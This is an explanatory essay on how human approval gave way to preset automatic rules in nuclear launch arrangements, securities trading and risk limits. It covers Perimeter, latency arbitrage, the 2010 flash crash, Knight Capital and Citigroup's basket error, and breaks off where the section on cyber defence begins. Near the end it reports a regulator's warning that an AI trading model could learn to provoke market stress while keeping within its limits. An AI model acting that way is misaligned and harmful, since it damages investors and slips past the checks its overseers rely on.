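Presidents have sometimes delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised American forces to use them in air defence under certain conditions, because a bomber might arrive before anyone could reach him. By the end of the decade he had also given some senior commanders permission to retaliate if an attack cut them off from the president, and Lyndon Johnson kept a version of these arrangements in 1964. The arrangements authorised use in advance for the same reasons as a doctrine statement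 on a warship, but they gave the authority to other people rather than to a machine.

The Soviet Union came closer to automation with Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, leaders would activate the system in a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes and tremors, and check whether it could still communicate with the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact with the high command, permission to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

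Soviet designers had considered a version without the officers, but the leadership rejected it. It is unclear whether the officers would have exercised any real judgment, because they would have had little means of checking the system's signals that their country was under nuclear attack and their commanders were dead.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies can wait when an alarm looks doubtful. If he was right, automating part of the response protected the leader's decision by removing its deadline. The benefit depended on Perimeter avoiding the kind of error the satellites made in 1983, which is presumably why it was designed to detect explosions rather than launches. A senior Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but nobody outside Russia can confirm how much of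 it now depends on people.

### Why the same pressure had different results

Four features separate the two groups more clearly than the number of seconds available. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors fall in between.

| | Phalanx and vehicle protection | Orbital interceptors | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | A fast object about to hit the defender | A rising missile, which can resemble a space launch | Whatever the war plan lists, after a judgement that an attack is real |
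| Cost of a wrong action | Usually a few lives nearby | A destroyed rocket, and possibly a crisis with a nuclear power | Possibly millions of lives and a nuclear war |
| Cost of waiting | The ship or vehicle and its crew | Warheads get past the first layer | Missiles in silos, but launching them saves no city from warheads already in flight |
| Other protection | Almost none at that range | Later layers of defence | Submarines that survive a first strike |

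The second and third rows can be combined into a rough rule. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, W the loss from acting on a false one, and L the extra loss from waiting when it is real. Acting at once is better on average if

p > W / (W + L)

If failing to fire at a real attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and firing by mistake would kill two, as in the Tornado, then firing is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack exceeds about 5%. If a mistaken nuclear war would be a thousand times worse than losing the chance to launch before impact, the president should wait unless he is more than 99.9% sure the attack is real. A warning system that has produced false alarms like those of 1979 and 1983 cannot provide that certainty within ten minutes.

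The last row determines L. Phalanx has no backup that can respond later, whereas US submarines at sea could still retaliate hours or days after an attack, even if it destroyed many of the country's 400 silo-based missiles. Without the submarines, waiting would mean losing the ability to respond at all, and the pressure to launch on a warning, or to let a machine do so, would be much greater.

The type of target also matters because it affects whether measurements are enough to decide when to fire. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, needs only radar measurements such as range, speed and direction. When the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, his best argument was that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, which was a judgement about the enemy's intentions. Designers can write a rule that treats a small attack as doubtful,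 but an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it by launching a small attack.

North Korea has a small arsenal and fears a strike on its leadership, so it cannot wait as safely as a larger power can before launching. A law it adopted in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its system of command. "Automatically" may refer to a standing order to officers rather than to a machine. Either way, leaders make the decision to launch in advance, before anyone can know which attack or false alarm will trigger it.

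## How competition removed people from individual trades

In missile defence, the speed of the incoming weapon determines how much time an officer has to approve a shot. Nothing similar forces anyone to buy or sell a share within a second. For most of the twentieth century, people traded by voice and on paper, and a person agreed to each trade. People stopped approving individual trades mainly because firms whose computers traded without human approval took the profitable trades and left the unprofitable ones to slower firms.

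### How a slow price loses money

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a number of shares, usually with a limit on the price. The exchange's computer keeps unfilled orders in an order book, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. When a new order matches one in the book, the exchange completes the trade at once, without asking whoever placed the earlier order. Anyone with an order in the book has therefore approved a trade in advance, at a price that may now be out of date.

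A market maker keeps open orders both to buy and to sell, for example at $10.00 and $10.02. It earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, when one customer sells to it and another buys from it. High-frequency trading firms use computers to revise these orders many times a second. They had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026).

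If news raises the value of the share from $10.01 to $10.05, the market maker's offer to sell at $10.02 becomes stale. Whoever reacts first can buy at that price and gain three cents a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping or picking off, and researchers call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a trader can act.

Suppose two market makers each trade 1,000 shares at a time. On a typical day, each makes 100 ordinary trades, and the share's value jumps by four cents 40 times. At one firm, an employee must confirm every change of price. Rival computers react long before she can press a key, so they trade with the firm at its old price all 40 times. The other firm's computer changes prices by itself and avoids this 30 of the 40 times.

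| | A person confirms each change | The computer acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Earned on 100 ordinary trades | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Trades at a stale price | 40 | 10 |
| Lost on those trades | $1,200 | $300 |
| Result for the day | −$200 | +$700 |

The slower firm might try to recover the loss by charging more. A market maker breaks even when

half the spread = size of the jump × share of its trades made at a stale price

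For the firm with human approval, that is 4 × 40/140, or about 1.14 cents, and for its rival it is 4 × 10/110, or about 0.36 cents. If prices move in whole cents, the slower firm has to buy at $9.99 and sell at $10.03. Ordinary customers will go to the rival, which still offers $10.00 and $10.02. The slower firm loses the trades whose profits covered its mistakes, and other traders come to it mainly when its price is wrong.

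The firm could compromise by letting the computer cancel old prices without permission and asking the employee to approve only new ones. That would prevent most of the sniping, but the firm would have no price in the order book while she decided, and its new order would then queue behind rivals' orders at the same price. If prices changed faster than she could approve them, the firm would hardly ever trade.

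Even slight delays can hurt automated traders. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) describes research on one stock on a German exchange, in which a 1% longer delay was associated with a 0.9% higher chance that the order book would move against the trader.

### From floor specialists to automatic matching

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a member who matched buy and sell orders and traded with his own money when either was scarce. Computers delivered orders to specialists long before replacing them. From 1978 an electronic network carried orders between exchanges, but the specialist still executed them from a paper printout. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, the veteran trader William Lupien recalled that the exchanges could have automated this step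 but that the NYSE "didn't want to". The specialists had a commercial reason to keep the step, because handling each order let them see early who wanted to buy and sell.

Nasdaq, an electronic market without a floor, went further after the crash of October 1987. Its market makers displayed prices on screens but still did much of their business by telephone. As prices plunged, some pulled out, and the telephones could not keep up with the automated price display. Nasdaq already had a system that executed small orders automatically, but joining it was optional until Nasdaq made it compulsory for market makers in 1988. They could then no longer decline small orders at the prices they displayed, so in this case a rule did remove the need for a person to consent to each trade.

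Day traders known as "SOES bandits", after the Small Order Execution System, soon exploited market makers who were slow to update their prices. Market makers had lost the right to refuse a trade, so their only protection was to keep every price current, which computers did better than people.

In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, adopted an order protection rule that favoured fast quotes. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) gives an example in which Exchange A displays an offer to sell at $29.99, so Exchange B cannot complete a sale at $30.00 without first sending an order to A. The rule protected only quotes that a computer could trade with immediately and automatically. If a person on the NYSE floor had to answer first, other markets could ignore the NYSE's better price.

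An exchange could still keep the human step, but it would lose that protection. The NYSE handled about 79% of trading in its own listed stocks in January 2005 and about 25% in October 2009. Over the same period, its average time to execute a small order fell from about 10 seconds to 0.7. In 2008 it replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who, unlike specialists, do not see orders before other traders. The rule was only one cause of these changes. Electronic rivals were also winning business by trading faster.

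Gillison (2026), in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*, reports that the SEC's commissioners voted unanimously in June to propose dropping the rule. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, expects that changes could come in early 2027. The SEC argues partly that markets are now so automated and fast that they no longer need the rule. Repeal is unlikely to bring people back, because a market maker with slow prices would lose money with or without the rule.

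### The machine that typed

Thomas Peterffy's trading firm, Timber Hill, automated its Nasdaq trades in 1987. A trader was supposed to type each order into a Nasdaq terminal, but Peterffy's engineers cut into the terminal's wiring and connected it to their own computer, which traded by itself. A senior Nasdaq official came to see how the firm was trading so much and found a single terminal attached to a computer. He later phoned to say the rules required traders to enter all orders through the keyboard, and gave the firm a week to comply. Peterffy tells this story in *'We Built A Robot That Types'* (Kestenbaum, 2015).

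The engineers built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the orders. On busy days it sounded like a machine gun, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). Interactive Brokers, Timber Hill's successor, also describes Nasdaq's demand and the typing machine in its company history. These accounts all come from Peterffy or his company, so details such as the one-week deadline rest on his word.

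The machine met the rule, which required a keyboard but did not require a person to judge each order. Nobody approved the individual orders, even nominally. Nasdaq may not have lost a safeguard, however, because a typist copying orders from Peterffy's computer would have slowed trading without necessarily catching errors.

Options exchanges later wrote rules that did require human involvement. (An option is a right to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date.) In 1999 the new International Securities Exchange (ISE) proposed to ban many orders that a computer had created and sent "without manual input". Peterffy's group objected. Its lawyer, Battan (1999), warned in *Interactive Brokers Comment on ISE Amendment* that firms would add "artificial and potentially inaccurate manual steps" simply to comply. He also quoted the exchange's reason for the proposal, a fear that customers'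 computers would trade at market makers' prices before the market makers' own computers could update them.

The SEC approved the ISE's rule and then, in September 2000, a similar one at the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE). In its *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000), the SEC accepted that automated customers could gain a significant advantage over market makers without such a rule. Both exchanges thus required human input to slow down automated customers and protect market makers, but did not require anyone to check whether a trade was wise.

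Battan's prediction came true within months. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2000), CBOE reported that professional traders were complying with such rules at other exchanges in name only, by having a person press a key to send each computer-generated order. CBOE proposed to treat an order as electronic even if someone had added a minimal human step. Yet its *Regulatory Circular RG 02-72* (2002) described a violation as sending an order without any manual intervention, "however minimal", which implies that one keystroke would satisfy the rule. The rule CBOE finally deleted contained no clause against minimal steps.

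The Philadelphia exchange dropped its version of the rule in 2003. CBOE deleted its own in January 2005 because its market makers could by then manage their exposure faster, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005). When the ISE repealed its version in March 2005, it pointed out that both rivals had already done so, according to the SEC's notice of that repeal (2005).

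These formal repeals are exceptions. Most firms that stopped confirming each trade did so because confirmation lost them business, and they did not need a regulator to lift a requirement first.

### Races of a few microseconds

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured how fast this competition has become using the messages that trading firms sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data can't show this because it records the trader who bought at a stale price but not those who tried and arrived too late. The study covered about 2.2 billion messages for FTSE 350 stocks over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

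They found about one race a minute, or roughly 500 in a trading day, for each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies. The most common race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A human reaction takes more than 20,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change, and the average race was worth only about half of one. But races made up about a fifth of trading volume, so the small gains added up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. They calculate that a market design without such races would cut what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%. Across share markets worldwide, the sums at stake come to about $5 billion a year, though this figure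 is the least certain because it is extrapolated from 43 days on one exchange.

Newer evidence is less direct. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders reaching the computers of the Chicago futures exchange CME within microseconds of one another, as they would in a race. But CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so races are only the leading explanation, and the London study is still the better measurement.

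Access to data also separates fast firms from slower ones. In 2015 and 2016, firms that bought data directly from US exchanges saw a new price within tens of microseconds, while users of the official combined feed waited about 1,128 microseconds, according to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026). The combined feed has since become faster. Even in 2015, its delay was far shorter than a person's reaction time, so buying faster data could not have made up for the time a person needed to confirm a trade.

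### What people still approve

People in trading firms now decide which algorithm to run, when to change it and how much it may trade. Since 2018, European Union rules have required someone designated by senior management to authorise an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also set limits beforehand, such as on the number, price and value of the algorithm's orders.

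This is authorisation in advance, and how well it works depends on the limits. Suppose a manager lets an algorithm hold at most 20,000 shares of the $10 stock. She cannot predict its next trade, but she knows that a four-cent jump against a full position will cost $800. She has judged the size of a possible loss, which a clerk confirming each price change might never have considered.

Nasdaq also tried approving automated systems in advance. A market maker had to apply before letting a computer update its quotes "without a physical entry", and to amend the application when the system changed. From 2003 firms no longer needed Nasdaq's consent and could proceed after five days' notice unless it objected. Nasdaq abolished the filing in 2005 (SEC, 2005). It had found no reason to reject an application or attach conditions, and had learned more from talking to the firms' programmers and traders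 than from the filings.

Nasdaq had introduced the requirement because its computers had limited capacity, so the lack of rejections does not prove that the reviews were careless. Nasdaq could still temporarily restrict automated orders if they threatened its systems. The flash crash of May 2010 later showed that markets needed stronger protection against automated trading.

### Whether investors gained

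Investors probably gained from replacing people with computers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites research from 2011 in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. The earlier example suggests why. The computerised market maker could break even with a spread about a third as wide as its slower rival's, because fewer traders exploited its out-of-date prices. Peterffy agrees that automation made trading much cheaper for everyone.

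He told Kestenbaum that saving another three milliseconds has "absolutely no social value", and he supports rules to slow trading down. The race resembles the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since each firm has to pay for speed to stop faster rivals from trading against its outdated prices. Investors bear the cost through wider spreads. Market makers may also offer fewer shares when this sniping becomes more common, according to research that *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) draws on.

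Both sides can be right because they are making different comparisons. Spreads narrowed when computers replaced people, so trading can be much cheaper than it was in 1987. It can still cost more in today's computerised market than it would in one where a few microseconds did not matter, which is the comparison behind the London estimates.

Exchanges could end the race without bringing back human approval. In 2015 Budish and two other economists proposed that exchanges hold frequent auctions, for instance every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously. The exchange would treat all orders arriving within an interval as simultaneous, so firms would compete mainly on price. But a tenth of a second is too short for a person to react. Giving a person 15 seconds to judge each trade would make the intervals 150 times as long, and investors would have to wait that long to trade while prices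 elsewhere kept moving.

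## Automatic limits that replaced human checks in trading

When firms stopped having people approve each trade, their main protection against bad trades became preset limits that computers enforced. These limits can reject an order that is too large, forbid a trade at an extreme price or pause a whole market. Official inquiries into failures in 2010, 2012 and 2022 describe what happened when such limits were missing or too loose and people had to catch the mistakes themselves.

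### The flash crash of May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. In that earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time. These figures come from a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

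Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts and, finding few other buyers, resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Each of those trades counted as volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a 9% rule sells 900 in the next. If firms passing the same contracts back and forth push the total to 30,000, the rule sells 2,700, even though no new buyer has appeared.

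By 2:45:28 the E-Mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders left in the book were less than 1% of the morning's level. A rule in the Chicago exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The futures rose by more than 40 points, or nearly 4%, in the next three minutes, according to testimony by CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange. CME Group urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

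The five-second pause was too short for most traders to think much, so it probably helped mainly by giving new buy orders time to arrive before the next sale.

Many people blamed the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which the official report did not name. The company replied, in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that its trade could not have caused the fall because the E-Mini had risen during the trade. That rise came only after the pause, but the company has a point, because its selling did far more damage when buyers were scarce. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it, while prices were climbing.

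Human checks played a part in a separate crisis in individual stocks. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that people could review the situation. At about 2:45, many of these systems stopped at the same time. Staff had to work out whether the data were wrong, how much their firm had lost and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

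Each firm was sensible to be cautious, but their combined caution left some stocks with no real buyers. Sell orders then matched "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that market makers posted only because they were required to quote a price. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. If every firm applies a human check at the same moment, they can all lose the trading partners they depend on.

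### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, it installed new software for its order router, which divides customers' orders into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a signal that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, and in 2005 it had moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete.

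On the eighth server, the signal therefore started a program that had no way to detect when it should stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes.

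Staff had nearly an hour and a half to prevent this, so speed does not explain why they failed. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that included the router's name and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. At the unwanted positions' average rate of growth, Knight would have passed the limit in about one second, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders.

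Knight's staff could have stopped the trading by disconnecting the router, but they had no instructions on when to do so. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, with only a few minutes to act, they misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well and increased the loss. A cruder response that required no diagnosis, such as switching the router off, would have worked better.

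### The basket that Citigroup's trader mistyped

On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of stocks traded together. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader then had several chances to catch the error. The trader checked a field that normally shows the basket's value, but its price feed had failed and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the sign. A window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode all those that the system allowed traders to override. The trader then clicked OK on a last window, which correctly showed the value of the remaining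 orders as about $196 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the orders.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as typed | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by blocks that a trader could not override | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
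| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The human approval here was clearly nominal. The trader had as long as they wanted, and the final window displayed the right number. But a list of 711 warnings, most of them about single stocks, gave little help in finding the one fact that mattered. The warning about the basket's total value was near the bottom and indicated only that the system could not calculate it. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that traders could easily "click through" such alerts.

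The people assigned to monitor trading did no better. The usual monitoring desk was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders while its staff phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why European markets were falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

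The trader's veto was useful because the selling algorithm was slow. It was spreading the sale over the rest of the day, and after 14 minutes it had sold well under 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket from 2013. The same limit would have stopped the whole order in London, but nobody had installed it there. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup set a London limit of $4 billion. That would reject a repeat of the same mistake, but it is 69 times the order the trader intended. If a trader mistyped a basket of that intended size at 50 times its value, it would pass the limit, though a tighter limit on single stocks might catch part of the order.

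### Checks before an order leaves the firm

The SEC adopted its main rule on such checks, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker's systems to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker itself must control the financial checks, even when a customer sends orders directly to an exchange under the broker's name.

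Checks slow orders down. Before the rule, some brokers attracted fast customers by letting them skip the checks, a practice known as naked access. Because the rule applies to every broker, careful brokers no longer lose those customers.

Knight was already subject to this rule when its router failed. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router failed. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate confirming only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The chief executive did not notice that the wording was wrong, which shows that senior approval can be as much a formality as a trader's click.

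The European rules on authorising algorithms also require a firm to test an algorithm away from live markets before using it, and to have a kill function that can cancel all the firm's unfilled orders at once. The kill function is a veto, so someone has to notice the problem and be willing to act. At Citigroup, the trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket.

Another European requirement is closer to the approval step that trading firms gave up. After an algorithm has repeated its strategy a preset number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. If Knight had set such a limit at 10,000 trades, its router, at about 1,500 trades a second, would have stopped within seven seconds and stayed off, even if no one had read the emails. Someone could still have turned it back on without finding the cause, but each restart would have allowed only another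 seven seconds of trading.

The British rules likewise require firms to test and monitor their systems. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never followed an order through the whole chain, according to the PRA. Testing the whole chain matters when each system relies on another to catch a mistake.

Limits also weaken when people stop paying attention to them. In March 2020, as the pandemic unsettled prices, Citigroup changed one limit so that a stock's orders were suspended after a price move of 15% rather than 5%. Nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a maximum order value 985 times in about a year without the approval that the firm's policy required. FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, lists similar failings on the *Market Access Rule* page of its 2026 report. Some firms set their limits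 at unreasonable levels, could not justify them, or had no reliable way to return a temporary limit to its earlier value.

An organisation that replaces individual approvals with a limit therefore still needs people to set the limit and keep it suitable. They do not have to do this within seconds, so the work is easier to do well but also easier to postpone.

### Price bands and pauses

A firm's limits protect it from its own mistakes. Exchanges also need protection from orders that look acceptable one at a time but together drive a price to absurd levels. In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers that paused trading in a large company's stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. These reacted only after the price had moved, whereas the limit up–limit down rules, which the SEC approved in 2012 and made permanent in 2019, prevent trades at extreme prices.

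Under the LULD Plan, the agreement among exchanges that sets out these rules, computers calculate

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

where the reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For large companies' stocks above $3, the percentage is 5% for most of the day and 10% in the last 25 minutes.

For example, if such a stock has a reference price of $40, its band runs from $38 to $42. A faulty program sends an order to sell 5,000 shares at any price, when buyers want 2,000 shares at $38 or more and the next buyer offers only $30. Without a band, the program sells the other 3,000 shares at $30, for $24,000 less than they would fetch at $38. With the band, it sells 2,000 shares and the exchange will not complete a trade at $30. If the remaining 3,000 shares stay on offer at $38, the stock enters a "limit state". If buyers do not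 take the shares and the seller does not cancel within 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause.

A fifteen-second pause is long enough for one quick human judgement, and a five-minute pause is long enough for a telephone call. Pauses therefore restore some of the time for human review that was lost to automation. But trading can resume when the pause ends even if nobody has looked at the faulty program, so a circuit breaker is not an approval step.

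The band also limits how fast a price can fall, but not how far. The reference price follows the market, and computers can update it every 30 seconds if the change is at least 1%. If the $40 stock fell steadily by 4% every five minutes, its price would stay within 5% of the recent average and never touch the lower band. After an hour it would be worth about $24.50. The formula would allow this fall whether it was a fair response to terrible news or the work of a faulty algorithm.

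Pauses for the entire market follow a simpler rule, described in Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends it for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed those halts, concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm. This is moderate evidence at best, because the group's members had helped to run the system and nobody can observe the same days without the halts. The pandemic was also real news, and a pause could only give investors time to absorb it.

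### When safeguards got in one another's way

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in China, automatic trading pauses added to the confusion. The main trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which each hold a collection of stocks but trade like a single stock. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the stocks it owns, traders buy the fund and sell the stocks until the prices match. To do this, they need to know what the stocks are worth.

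That morning many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. The TRADE reported that the SEC's study drew attention to the exchange's manual openings, in which people still helped to set the first price. Nearly half of the funds' stocks did not start trading on time because of safeguards against a sell-off, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Without those prices, fund prices fell rapidly and hit their bands. Exchanges declared 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in 327 funds and similar products, an average of more than three each.

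Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that SEC chair Mary Jo White said some funds had traded far below the value of their holdings. Investors who sold then got a poor price even though the price bands were working as designed. Late openings cannot fully explain the price swings, since a large fund of Nasdaq stocks also swung sharply although those stocks had opened on time. About 80% of such products had no trading pause.

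The bands have nonetheless become the standard protection. In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the committee that administers them found no need to change their width. The SEC approved bands for overnight trading in 2026, and in their LULD Plan filing the exchanges expected both the new hours and the bands to start on 6 December 2026. The bands would apply between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. Fewer people will be watching then, and fewer traders will be there to correct a bad price. Futures already trade overnight with their own limits. Trading in S&P 500 futures pauses for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

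### Cancelling a trade or paying for it

Limits allow some bad trades through, and markets can tolerate this because a trade is a promise to exchange money and shares, which can be cancelled. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier level. Smaller deviations stood, so whether a small investor who had sold at less than half price got everything back or nothing depended on a threshold that officials chose that evening.

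Cancelling trades also harms some traders. Suppose a market maker bought 1,000 shares at $10 during the crash, down from $30, and resold them minutes later at $28. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm still owes 1,000 shares. It must buy them at $30, so it loses $2,000 instead of making $18,000. Fear of such losses was one reason firms stopped trading that afternoon. The SEC approved clearer cancellation rules in September 2010.

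When a mistaken trade isn't reversed, someone has to bear the loss. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the cost of their own errors, which gave both a reason to install better limits. But Knight's orders also moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and other investors who traded them in those 45 minutes gained or lost money as a result. In air defence, a wrong shot can't be reversed or made good with money. A preset limit on Patriot could have reduced the number of wrong shots in 2003, but it couldn't have undone the first.

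### Removing the reward for speed

Limits leave the race itself in place. Two proposals would make it less profitable to be a few microseconds faster.

IEX, which the SEC approved as an exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, delaying them by 350 microseconds. Its own computer can reprice certain orders without the delay, so when prices change elsewhere, it can move those orders before a fast trader's order emerges from the coil. The delay alone would not protect an ordinary quote, because the market maker's cancellation would be delayed as much as the order of a trader trying to exploit the quote.

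Rivals objected that a delayed exchange would display prices others could not reliably trade at. The SEC decided that a delay of less than a millisecond was too short to matter under its order protection rule. In 2020 it let IEX reprice some publicly displayed orders when a formula predicts that the price is about to move. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged that decision and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022. IEX still operates, but it handles only a few percent of American share trading, so most of the competition on speed continues elsewhere.

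Delays can also help some traders at the expense of others. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that some market makers' orders could avoid. When those market makers saw a large order hit other exchanges, they could cancel their own orders on Alpha before it arrived. Researchers found that trading became more expensive in the wider market.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed the frequent auctions described earlier. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), they studied price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. Between 2005 and 2011, faster trading cut the typical gap's duration from 97 milliseconds to 7 and altered who made the money, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

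When auctions run every tenth of a second, a trader who is 100 microseconds faster benefits only if news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or about one time in a thousand. Competition on price removes much of the remaining advantage. If a share's value jumps to $10.05 while a market maker still offers it at $10.02, several fast traders will bid against one another in the same auction until the price is close to $10.05, so the market maker loses little.

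The main objection is practical. An exchange that switched to auctions on its own could lose customers to rivals that trade continuously, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data. Investors would also have to wait briefly without knowing what price they would get. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds until 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. In the United States, auctions a tenth of a second apart would also fit badly with the order protection rule, which requires immediate trades. Dropping that rule, as the SEC proposed in 2026, would remove this legal obstacle but not the commercial ones.

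Slower matching would help safety because firms would no longer lose trades over a few microseconds and could run longer automatic checks. One such check, which Knight lacked, compares the orders leaving a firm's router with those that entered it.

### Regulators and AI traders

Regulators have begun to ask whether these controls are enough for trading systems that learn. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that an AI model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Such a model could keep every order within its size limit and every trade within its price band, so the limits would reduce the damage but would not detect the strategy.

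FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists AI agents that act "without human validation and approval" as a risk and suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, but does not specify where. In trading, the decisions slow enough for a person to judge are those that preceded the three failures: which algorithm to use for a large sale, whether new software is on every server, and how large a basket any one trader may send.

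## Automated response to cyberattacks

Network defenders also rely on preset rules that software enforces, but an intruder, unlike a faulty trading program, can study the rules and work around them. Defenders have to detect an intrusion, decide how serious it is, contain it, fix whatever let it in and, in rare cases, strike back. Some of these stages are more automated than others.

| Stage | What software often does by itself | What usually still needs a person |
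|---|---|---|
| Detect | Scans files, network traffic and log-ins, and raises alerts | Searching for intruders who set off no alert |
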